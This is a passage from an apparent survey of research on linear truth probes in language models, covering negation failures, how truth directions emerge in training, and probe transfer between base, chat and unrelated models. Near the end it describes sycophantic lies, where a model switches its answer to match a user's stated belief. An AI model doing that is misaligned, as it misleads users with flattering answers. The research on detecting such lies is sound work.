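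The classifier's accuracy on simple statements is 94% or 95%, depending on the version of the paper. Its reported accuracy on lies that a model tells in more realistic conversations ranges from 82% in the conference abstract to 95% in a summary of *Truth is Universal* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The summary describes 52 scenarios and reports 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The size of the classifier's advantage over logistic regression is therefore unclear. In the discussion below the summary, Bürger accepted that $t_G$ might be a combination of other features. It had worked on new topics, new kinds of statement and different final punctuation, but he thought many more tests were necessary.

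Poulis and colleagues measured $t_G$ and $t_P$ across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that their relative strength changed. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and $t_G$ about 9%. At layer 12, the only layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, which was declining.

The equation above predicts that a probe trained on plain statements will get negated statements backwards in the early layers, fail to separate them where the two directions are equally strong, and classify them correctly in later layers. This fits the reversed scores described earlier for the same model's early layers, and the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw in Llama 2 13B. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property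 of how models represent truth.

### Eight Llama models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that negation failures depend more on the model than on the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about a topic and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. The probes were logistic regression, difference of means, a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, and a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between true and false statements. The six topics were animals, cities, chemical elements, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish vocabulary.

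| Model | Layer probed | Topics on which probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base and chat) | 12 and 13 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B (base and chat) | 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base and chat) | 12 and 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | 33 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (chat) | 33 | 6 of 6 |

Transfer improved with the models' general ability, as measured by standard benchmarks, which doesn't always increase with size. Llama 3.1 8B is smaller than Llama 2 13B but did equally well on transfer. Transfer also reached four topics in Mistral-7B, which comes from another developer and has similar benchmark results. From Llama 2 13B Chat upwards, the choice of probe made little difference.

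The counts make the trend look more precise than it is. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe guessing at random would succeed on about three of the six topics. Succeeding on four is therefore weak evidence by itself. Failing on all six is less likely to be luck, and it suggests that probes in Llama 2 7B often gave false negated statements higher truth scores than true ones.

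The choice of layer is another problem. Bao and colleagues picked the layer at which true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama 3.1 8B this gave layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. The same model might have passed the test on more topics a few layers later. Llama 2 7B might also have improved in later layers, or it might never have formed a direction that works with negation. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it supports a link between a model's ability and how general its truth direction is at the chosen layer, but it doesn't show that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction at any layer.

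Bao and colleagues also checked whether a probe could create a truth direction where the model had none. They replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and trained the probes on statements about animals, such as "The salmon is a fish."

| Probe | AUROC with random weights | AUROC with trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Small neural network | 0.52 | 1.0 |
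| Difference of means | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The separation therefore comes from what the model learned in training. But this control used only one topic, and a trained model could pass it just by representing how closely "salmon" and "fish" go together.

In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", although "or" was harder on three topics. They also worked on school and professional exam questions, generally better than probes trained on those questions. As with negation, probes transferred better to "and" and "or" statements in more capable models.

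Bao and colleagues then used one of the probes to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. The model was right 55.3% of the time. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. It therefore accepted about 93% of the right answers and almost two thirds of the wrong ones. So a direction that transfers well can still be a fairly weak detector of a model's own mistakes.

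### How predicting the next word can produce a truth direction

Ordinary pretraining data doesn't label sentences as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to separate them. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* attributes this to the tendency of true statements to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who has just written that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to go on to write that the Earth is flat.

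The researchers looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events by whether they happened. About 2.1% of the event mentions were labelled as certainly false. If these had been scattered at random, both mentions would have been labelled false in 0.044% of pairs from the same article. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high. The evidence is indirect, because an article can truthfully report that something didn't happen.

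To study the effect in isolation, the researchers trained small models on four-token sequences. Each sequence contained a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that checks the first pair therefore knows how far to trust its memory when predicting the last token. When there are many possible attributes, this reduces its average prediction loss by

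$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even in mostly accurate text, there is a small reward for noticing falsehoods.

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer, and its weights show how it could do the check. From the subject, the layer writes in the attribute it has memorised and subtracts the subject. From the attribute, it does the reverse, writing in the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracting the attribute. If all four changes have strength 1, their sum is

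$$\big(u_{g(x)} - e_x\big) + \big(e_{g^{-1}(y)} - u_y\big)$$

where $e_x$ marks the subject $x$, $g(x)$ is its correct attribute, $u_y$ marks the attribute $y$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to. If the text says "Paris", everything cancels. If it says "Rome", the sum contains Paris and Italy's capital with a plus sign, and France's capital and Rome with a minus sign.

At this point no linear probe can reliably separate true from false, because the leftovers are different for every false statement. Normalisation then divides the whole vector by its length. Suppose that, before the layer adds anything, the vector at the attribute contains a 1 for the current word and a 1 for its position. The layer averages what it writes from the two tokens, so a false statement adds four leftovers of size one half. The vector's length is then $\sqrt{3}$, compared with $\sqrt{2}$ for a true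 statement. After division, the position entry is 0.71 for every true statement and 0.58 for every false one, so a linear probe can separate true from false.

The same shrinking makes the numbers at the model's output smaller, which flattens its predicted probabilities. After a false statement, the model therefore gives less probability to its memorised answer, and this reduces its prediction loss.

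A small model with all its weights trainable memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches when 99% of its training sequences were true. True and false became linearly separable quite suddenly, after around 7,500 batches. Small transformers trained on ordinary factual sentences followed a similar course. Fully trainable models developed no separation when every training sequence was true, as one would expect if the incentive to separate true from false comes from having to tell the two kinds of text apart.

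Llama 3 8B, a large pretrained model, also behaved as the theory predicts in some respects. It gave the correct ending of a factual statement about 4.5 times less probability when the preceding sentences were false than when they were true. Adding the difference-of-means direction to its hidden states at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again.

### What the Pythia checkpoints confirmed

To see whether the two stages also occur in a large model, the researchers tested saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. They gave it four factual statements at a time. The first three served as context and were either all true or all false, and the researchers used the probe to classify which. The last column below shows how much more uncertain the model's next prediction was after false context than after true context, measured by entropy.

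| Training step | Facts completed correctly (%) | Probe AUROC | Extra entropy after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2 | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2 | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.831 | 0.518 |

As in the small models, Pythia memorised many facts early, and its sensitivity to false context continued to grow afterwards. But there was no sudden second stage. The probe improved while the model was memorising facts, perhaps because a real model is trained on new facts throughout. The AUROCs are also noisy. The untrained model scored 0.383, when it should have been close to 0.5, so little can be concluded from the small rise after step 80,000.

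In Pythia, the separation built up gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no sign that normalisation caused it. The Pythia results therefore fit the proposed incentive better than the proposed mechanism. Other routes to a truth direction are possible, and the researchers don't claim theirs is the only one.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* covers only left-to-right prediction, but its calculation also applies to training on masked words, which would provide the same incentive. If the second attribute is hidden and the other three tokens are visible, checking the first pair saves the same $H_2(\rho)$ bits. The saving is the same if the first attribute is hidden instead, because the model can check the second pair.

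Masked training probably rewards a model for recognising false text, but less often, because the model learns only from the masked words. The model could also check whether the text is false at the masked word itself, as the masked model in the logic-language experiment may have done. Masked training therefore gives less reason to expect the result of that check in the hidden states of a complete sentence.

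### Known and unknown facts in small models

A model can check a statement this way only if it has memorised the relevant fact. Probes should therefore do worse on facts a model doesn't know, which matters most for small models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) examined this in 14 decoders from six families, with roughly half a billion to 3 billion parameters.

The study used sentence pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Vicidomini subtracted one sentence's hidden state from the other's in each pair, then found the single direction that best captured these differences across all pairs. This method needs labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true". Comparing it with logistic regression on the full hidden state shows how much of the available information lies outside that direction.

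| Statements tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Single axis (AUROC) | Full probe (AUROC) | Share of the probe's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 90% |
| CounterFact, which includes many obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 82% |
| CounterFact mixed with questions about misconceptions | 0.638 | 0.841 | 40% |

Vicidomini concludes that truth is concentrated along one direction when the model knows a fact and more diffuse when it doesn't. The model completed only 32% of 200 CounterFact prompts correctly, and, as expected, both the single axis and the full probe do worse on this dataset than on common facts. However, the axis's performance drops only slightly more than the full probe's, and the set of common facts is very small. The much larger drop in the last row comes from mixing different kinds of material, since a single axis has to fit all of it at once.

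Comparing models only partly supports the idea. The table below shows the base models for which Vicidomini reports at least two sizes, plus three others for comparison. All were tested on 250 CounterFact pairs.

| Base model | Prompts answered correctly (%) | Single axis (AUROC) | Full probe (AUROC) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28 | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
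| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36 | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Granite 1B | 26 | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite 3B | 34 | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 31 | 0.748 | 0.831 | 0.083 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33 | 0.616 | 0.644 | 0.028 |
| Phi-2 | 38 | 0.694 | 0.759 | 0.065 |

In all three families with several sizes, both the axis and the full probe improve as the models get larger and answer more prompts correctly. Vicidomini also claims that the gap between them shrinks as knowledge increases within a family. It does in Llama, but it grows slightly in Granite and between the two smallest Qwen models. A small gap can also mean that neither method works well, as in OLMo 2 1B. With only 200 prompts, each percentage of correct answers has a standard error of about three points, so some of the differences in knowledge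 are uncertain too.

The families also differ in ways that aren't explained by how much the models know. TinyLlama and OLMo 2 1B are about the same size and answered similar numbers of prompts, but the full probe scored 0.831 in the first and 0.644 in the second. A result from one small model could therefore be misleading about small models in general.

Other features were much the same across families. In every model, the layer where the axis worked best was between about 36% and 63% of the way through. Each layer adds two vectors to the hidden state, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. In all 14 models, an axis fitted to the attention vector at the best layer separated true from false better than one fitted to the hidden state. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the AUROC was 0.821 for the attention vector and 0.690 for the hidden state.

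Vicidomini also fitted a separate axis to each category of fact and measured the angles between these axes within each model. The pattern of angles can be compared even when two models have hidden states of different lengths. The patterns were similar to some degree in all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.798 after correction for measurement error. This is some of the best evidence that different families organise truth-related information in similar ways, although it doesn't mean that the weights of a probe trained on one model would work in another.

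These results make a poor probe score hard to interpret for small models. The model may not know the facts, or it may represent their truth in a way that one direction can't capture. Keeping only facts the model can complete reduces the first problem, and reporting a full linear probe alongside any single direction helps with the second.

The statements used to train a truth probe need to include negations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an axis fitted to plain statements scored 0.981 on other plain statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it got nearly all of the negated ones backwards. The direction that combined both kinds of statement scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The model could therefore represent the truth of negated statements, but a probe trained only on plain statements would have missed it.

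Truth probes may work less well when judging a statement takes several steps, even if the model knows the relevant facts. Poulis and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe reached an AUROC of about 1 when the list had two cities. The score fell sharply with three cities and was about 0.75 with five, even though the probe had trained on statements of the same kind. The longer lists drew on the same knowledge about where cities are, so the counting probably caused the drop.

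## Does a truth probe trained on one model work on another?

A probe trained on a base model can work unchanged on the chat version, because the chat version starts from the same weights. Unrelated models arrange information differently in their hidden states, so researchers must first fit a map from one model's hidden states to the other's. With a suitable map, a transferred probe can work almost as well as one trained on the second model, but the result depends heavily on the text used to fit the map.

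### A base model's probe on its chat version

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, and applied them unchanged to two models finetuned from it. One had only supervised finetuning, and the other was the official Instruct model, which had gone through every stage of post-training. They ran the same test on Mistral-7B and its Instruct version.

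The researchers used difference-of-means probes on the last token of each statement, at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. According to the paper's main text, four solved examples, two true and two false, came before each statement, but according to an appendix, the researchers used those examples only for steering and trained the probes on the statements alone.

The six sets of statements each covered a different topic. For each test, the researchers trained the probe on five sets and tested it on the remaining one. The table gives accuracies for the Llama models.

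| Test topic | Base model, own probe (%) | Supervised-finetuned model, own probe / base probe (%) | Instruct model, own probe / base probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 84.5 / 85.3 | 94.7 / 95.9 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 97.2 | 98.5 / 98.9 | 95.2 / 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 92.0 / 93.1 | 88.7 / 92.2 |
| Animals | 97.2 | 96.0 / 95.6 | 98.8 / 96.5 |
| Chemical elements | 92.0 | 94.9 / 97.0 | 96.2 / 95.1 |
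| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 77.6 / 77.7 | 82.5 / 80.9 |
| Average | 89.5 | 90.6 / 91.3 | 92.7 / 93.2 |

On the Instruct model, the base probe did better than the model's own probe on three topics and worse on the other three. The average difference, using the unrounded figures, is

$$\frac{1.26 + 3.76 + 3.45 - 2.29 - 1.05 - 1.61}{6} \approx 0.6$$

percentage points in the base probe's favour. The same calculation gives 0.7 points for the supervised-finetuned model and 1.9 for Mistral's Instruct version.

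The results show that replacing a model's own probe with the base model's probe reduces accuracy little or not at all on these topics. The gains don't mean that training a probe on the base model is better, though. The animal set has only 164 statements, so a difference of 2.3 points is about four statements. The model's own probe is also always tested on a topic it wasn't trained on, so its accuracy isn't an upper limit on what a probe could achieve there.

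On city statements, the probe trained on the base model scored 95.9% on the Instruct model but only 81.1% on the base model itself, which is a little surprising. Since the probe was the same, the improvement must come from the hidden states. Post-training seems to have made true and false city statements easier to separate along a direction that the base model already had.

Du and colleagues also steered the models' answers with these directions, much as Marks and Tegmark had done, in layers 8 to 12 for Llama. For false statements, if $P$ is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" before steering, and $\tilde P$ is the same difference afterwards, the effect is

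$$\frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P}$$

For example, moving from −0.8 to 0.64 gives 1.44 / 1.8, or 0.8. For true statements, the direction was reversed and the movement towards "FALSE" was measured. Across the six topics, the Instruct model's own direction had an average effect of 0.76 and the base direction 0.78. In Mistral, the averages were 0.73 and 0.74. The base direction therefore changed the chat models' answers as well as separating true statements from false ones.

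In another experiment, the researchers copied whole hidden states between models. Hidden states from the base model almost always worked in its descendants, but copying in the other direction often failed. The researchers conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones that the base model can't use. The probe tables don't include results for applying a chat model's probe to its base model, and this experiment is a reason to be more careful about doing that.

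The tables also leave out a planned model, a version of Mistral-7B with supervised finetuning only, which the researchers dropped because its performance was no better than guessing. They don't make clear whether they mean the model's own answers or the probes. In their experiments on where models store facts, the same model did well on city statements when the prompt included four examples, so the probes may have failed rather than the model. If so, the omitted model would be a counterexample to the general finding.

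The six topics also contain no negated statements. A probe trained on plain statements at around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B can fail when a statement contains "not", and the base probe could fail in the same way on the chat model. The result may not extend to other kinds of falsehood either, since Ying and colleagues found that post-training separates sycophantic lies from other kinds of untruth.

### Why shared weights help

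Finetuning usually changes a model's weights very little. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention weights of the chat model Vicuna-7B with those of two descendants that can also process images. The average size of the difference was about 0.03, compared with about 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral-7B, which have separate origins. Because finetuning changes the weights so little, each number in the hidden state is likely to keep roughly the same role, so the weights of a probe trained on the original model still line up with the right numbers in the finetuned one.

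The hidden states still move. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured this movement with probes for harmful requests rather than truth. The study used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each with an instruction-tuned descendant and another finetuned on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The difference-of-means direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC of the unmodified base probe changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

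A linear probe tolerates rotation partly because its score changes only with movement along its direction. In the earlier example about Paris and Baghdad, finetuning could change the second number by any amount without affecting the score.

Even rotation that does affect the probe may cost little. Suppose the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, and let $d'$ be the distance between their centres in units of that width. If the hidden states in each class spread equally in all directions, and the best direction has rotated by an angle $\varphi$, the old probe keeps a share $\cos\varphi$ of the separation:

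$$d'_{\text{old}} = d'_{\text{new}}\cos\varphi, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rotation of 30 degrees leaves 87% of the separation. If a new probe would have an AUROC of 0.93, the old one should still reach about 0.90. In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the base probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, compared with the 82% to 86% that the angles predicted. This suggests that some of the rotation was in directions the probes ignored.

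The type of training matters too. Tsatsos found that public checkpoints trained only with reinforcement learning differed very little from their base models. The cosine similarity between their hidden states was at least 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction. Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main experiment because they were too similar to the base models to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. Longer reinforcement learning could have a larger effect.

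### Attention heads that keep their role

Choi and colleagues asked whether the same parts of a network remain useful after finetuning. Each attention layer contains several heads, which process the text in parallel using separate weights. They trained a linear probe on each head's output at the last token of an answer to separate right answers from invented ones. A head's Truth Score is its probe's accuracy on held-out examples.

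Attention heads that scored well in one model also tended to score well in related models. Within the Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families, the correlation between a language model's head scores and those of the image-processing models built from it was 0.77 to 0.98. When the two models' scores came from different datasets, the correlation in the Vicuna family was still 0.51 to 0.64. Between Vicuna and Mistral, it was only 0.04 to 0.08.

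This is weaker evidence of transfer than reusing a probe's weights would provide, because the researchers trained new probes on each model. The correlations show that useful information stays in the same heads, but the probes could have different directions. The near-zero correlation with Mistral doesn't show that the two families represent truth differently, because heads have no natural order. The fifth head in a layer of Vicuna need not correspond to the fifth head in the same layer of Mistral.

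Choi and colleagues also rotated Vicuna's probe weights to line up with Mistral's, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.31. They take this as evidence that the two model families share some structure in different coordinates. But they fitted the rotation to Mistral's labelled probes, so some of the improvement could come from the fitting.

For ordinary chat finetuning, the paper's main evidence comes from changing the models' behaviour by strengthening the heads that scored high in the base model and weakening the others. Using scores from Vicuna's base model, Llama 2 7B, raised Vicuna's accuracy at recognising invented answers from 38.9% to 48.5%, while using Vicuna's own scores gave 38.5%. However, the task is a choice between two options, so even the best of these results is no better than guessing, which would get about 50%.

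As with MNLI, the labels mark whether an answer agrees with a supplied text rather than whether it is true of the world. In a typical item, a passage names the actress in a film who was born in Oman, and the right answer is the one that matches the passage. Another dataset pairs images with text that contradicts them. To use the text alone, the researchers had to swap the "yes" and "no" labels, since answers that were wrong about the image were right about the text.

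### Mapping one model's hidden states onto another's

Suppose that model A represents truth in the first of two numbers in its hidden state and model B represents it in the second. A probe with weights (1, 0) would detect truth in A but measure something unrelated in B. Swapping B's two numbers before applying the probe would fix this. Real models have thousands of numbers per vector and mix information across all of them, but a more complicated linear map can still convert B's vectors into a form that A's probe can use.

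Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fitted such maps by running the same prompts through a source model and a target model. The two hidden states for a prompt form a matched pair, so the method needs no labels. They took the hidden state of the last token three quarters of the way through each model and scaled it to length 1. If $X$ and $Y$ contain the centred hidden states of the source and the target, with one row per prompt, the map is the matrix $W$ that minimises

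$$\lVert Y - XW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The first term measures the map's error in predicting the target's hidden states. The second is the same kind of penalty as in logistic regression, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

The direction they transferred comes from an earlier paper by the same team, *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026). They ran 50 multiple-choice questions through the source model, once with each possible answer attached. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right answer, then averaged these differences across all the questions. To get the direction in the target model, they mapped all those hidden states into it and repeated the calculation. On a new question, the method picks the answer whose hidden state lies furthest along this direction.

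Armstrong and colleagues then compared the carried direction with one built from labels in the target model itself. They measured the result as recovery:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

Here $E_0$ is the accuracy of the target's ordinary answers, where each answer is the option that the target gives the highest average probability per token. $E_{\text{native}}$ is the accuracy with the target's own direction, and $E_{\text{carried}}$ is the accuracy with the carried direction.

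On the ARC science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scores 52% with its ordinary answers and 78% with its own direction. If a carried direction scored 65%, its recovery would be (65 − 52) / (78 − 52), or 50%. Recovery is 0% if the carried direction matches the ordinary answers and negative if it does worse.

### Recovery depends on what the map has seen

The experiment used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. This gives 110 pairs, counting transfer from model A to model B separately from transfer from B to A. The datasets were ARC and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. ARC has only nine target models because the two smallest models' own directions didn't improve on their ordinary answers by at least five points.

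The first version of the map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine areas. Later versions added or substituted other text. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Text used to fit the map | Recovery on ARC (%) | Recovery on TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 16 (−23 to 46) | 77 (69 to 85) |
| Ordinary questions, plus unlabelled answers from ARC and TruthfulQA | 88 (66 to 101) | 98 (97 to 100) |
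| Ordinary questions, plus unlabelled answers from two other datasets | 73 (41 to 93) | 82 (79 to 86) |
| School maths problems only | −66 (−95 to −34) | 15 (3 to 24) |
| No map, random direction in the target | −150 (−231 to −104) | −6 (−21 to 4) |

For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC, a recovery of 16% would mean an accuracy of about 56%, and a recovery of 88% would mean about 75%. The first map failed on ARC even though the prompts used to fit it included 600 ARC questions. Those prompts contained only the questions, so the map was not fitted to the differences between answers to the same question, which the correctness direction is based on.

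Armstrong and colleagues call this problem a lack of coverage. Let $s$ be the total squared variation of the fitting prompts along some direction in the source model. The penalty on large weights shrinks whatever the map carries along that direction by a factor of

$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a direction with $s = 9$ keeps 90% of its length, while one with $s = 0.25$ keeps 20%. If the prompts don't vary along a direction at all, the map keeps none of its length. The coverage score $c$ of a correctness direction is the share of its length left after this shrinking. Computing $c$ requires no labels from the target.

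The researchers also proved a limit on the error. If the two models' hidden states really are related linearly, the angle $\varphi$ between the expected carried and native directions satisfies

$$\sin\varphi \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. With full coverage, the two directions match exactly. Adding answers from the two datasets raised the average coverage on ARC from 0.58 to 0.83. Even with $\kappa = 1$, a coverage of 0.83 guarantees only that the directions are within about 34 degrees of each other, so the proof alone doesn't explain why recovery was as high as 88%.

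Across all maps and pairs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.71 on ARC and 0.68 on TruthfulQA. But coverage can't explain why recovery differed so much between the two datasets. With the map from ordinary questions, average coverage was 0.58 on ARC and 0.64 on TruthfulQA, while recovery was 16% on ARC and 77% on TruthfulQA.

TruthfulQA may be an easier test. Most questions in both datasets have four answer choices, so chance accuracy is about 25%. Given the models' other scores, chance accuracy would produce an average recovery of about −160% on ARC, close to the −150% observed for random directions. On TruthfulQA it would produce about −36%, but random directions reached −6%. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA must have been above chance, perhaps because its right answers differ from the wrong ones in some obvious way, such as wording.

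Another comparison suggests this. For each target, the researchers used no labels and found the direction along which its hidden states for the different answers varied most. That direction alone recovered 86% on TruthfulQA, but −14% on ARC. The carried direction's result on ARC is therefore better evidence than its result on TruthfulQA that the map carried something that wasn't already obvious from the target's unlabelled hidden states. On ARC, the carried direction did about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target.

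The source model also matters on ARC. Even with the better map, recovery for directions from the two smallest models ranged from −25% to 89%, depending on the target. Directions from every model with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered at least 86%. The smallest models' directions barely helped on ARC, if at all, even in the models they came from, so there was little benefit to transfer.

### Mapping between base and chat models

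Armstrong and colleagues repeated the test with four base models. In each table cell, the first number is recovery with the map from ordinary questions, and the second is recovery after adding the datasets' unlabelled answers.

| Source → target | ARC recovery (%) | ARC pairs | TruthfulQA recovery (%) | TruthfulQA pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base → its own instruct version | 44 → 80 | 4 | 85 → 99 | 4 |
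| Base → other instruct models | 24 → 88 | 32 | 72 → 97 | 40 |
| Instruct → its own base version | 34 → 92 | 2 | 98 → 101 | 4 |
| Instruct → other base models | −63 → 68 | 20 | 78 → 101 | 40 |
| Base → other base models | −9 → 61 | 6 | 89 → 100 | 12 |

With the first map, directions generally carried over better between a base model and its own instruct version than between models from different origins. The additional answers removed most of this advantage. On ARC, directions from base models even did slightly worse on their own instruct versions than on others, but four pairs from a single run are too few to rely on that difference.

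These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Du and colleagues, because Armstrong's team fitted a map even between a base model and a model derived from it, and didn't report results without one. For such closely related models, the map might be unnecessary or might even add errors.

### A check with true and false answers

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested whether a truth probe trained on one model could separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions when applied to another. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, and fitted the maps between models on 12,800 Wikipedia passages, with no question-and-answer prompts.

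They also carried the probe differently. If a probe scores model A's hidden states as $w^{\top}h_A$, and a map $M$ predicts those hidden states from model B's, then

$$w^{\top}h_A \approx w^{\top}(Mh_B + b) = (M^{\top}w)^{\top}h_B + \text{constant}$$

so $M^{\top}w$ is the matching probe for B. For truthfulness, the carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above 0.5.

That measure makes the loss look small because the original AUROCs were close to 1. The transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept only 65% to 79% of the separation between classes. For example, if a target model's own truth probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the transferred probe keeps 70% of that separation, the transferred probe's AUROC is about 0.91. It ranks about 9% of true-false pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3% for the target's own probe.

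The method used to map a probe's direction from one model to another can greatly affect how well the probe works. Mapping a probe forwards, as one would map a hidden state, preserved only 10% of the above-chance AUROC for truthfulness in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker found that a difference-of-means direction mapped forwards behaves much like the target model's own difference of means. In Gemma, the difference-of-means direction had an AUROC of only 0.596, although a probe that also adjusted for variation within each class worked well. The forward method used by Armstrong's team is therefore likely to work only where difference of means already works in the target model.

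Directions carried over from another model family were less successful at steering. For truthfulness, they had 44% to 69% of the effect of the target model's own direction. Within a single family, Du's team found that the base model's direction had almost the same effect as the target's own. Some of the loss between families may come from the maps between models, which predicted hidden states much less accurately for TruthfulQA than for ordinary text.

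### What a successful transfer shows

If a probe trained on one model works on another through a linear map, the two models must represent some of the same distinctions. The ARC results show this for models from different developers and of very different sizes, but only where the map has suitable data. They don't show that the models compute answers in the same way, or that their hidden states match on other kinds of text.

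The distinction the models share may also be something other than truth. Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment probes transferred as well as their truth probes did, so the method can transfer other features. Two models trained on similar text might both represent whether a claim is widely believed, and a map would transfer a probe for that just as easily. The map would also transfer a probe's mistakes. If the source probe reverses its labels on negated statements and the two models correspond closely, the transferred probe should do the same.

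Success on two datasets also doesn't mean that one truth direction works for both. Armstrong's team built separate directions for ARC and TruthfulQA. In their earlier work, *Correctness Is a Direction*, they found that models use largely independent parts of their hidden states for different kinds of correctness.

Fitting a map requires hidden states from both models, so outsiders can't use this method on a closed model. They can instead give the closed model's text to an open model and probe the open model's hidden states. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested this with five models, using probes for invented content. A probe's AUROC on text written by another model was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on text written by the model being probed. Probing an open model this way can help find errors in a closed model's answers, but it can't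 show whether the closed model internally represented those answers as false.

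## What do chat training and prompt format change about truth inside a model?

Du and colleagues found that a truth probe trained on a base model can work unchanged on the chat version when both read plain statements about cities or animals. But people mostly use chat models to answer questions, and they often say what they think the answer is. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes often fail on answers a model gives under pressure from a user's stated opinion, and fail more in chat models than in base models. The wording and length of the prompt also affect the results, which makes it harder to tell how much of the difference comes from chat training.

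### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues began with five kinds of truth:

| Kind | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides and three angles | A triangle has four sides and four angles |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
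| Ethical | A correct judgment that an action is or isn't wrong | The opposite judgment |

For the first four kinds, Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and then made each one false by adding "not", changing a number or swapping in wrong information. After poor examples were removed by hand, about 600 true and 600 false claims of each kind remained. The 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing dataset. Each claim appeared as an assistant's reply to a user, usually after the request "Please tell me a fact".

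The sycophantic lies came from the model's own answers to multiple-choice science and maths questions. Suppose the model answers A when given only the question. The researchers ask again, adding a short biography of a user with a relevant PhD who believes the answer is D. If the model switches to D, they label the answer a lie. In the matching honest example, the same user believes the answer is A, and the model answers A. The model agrees with the user both times, so a probe can't separate the two by detecting agreement.

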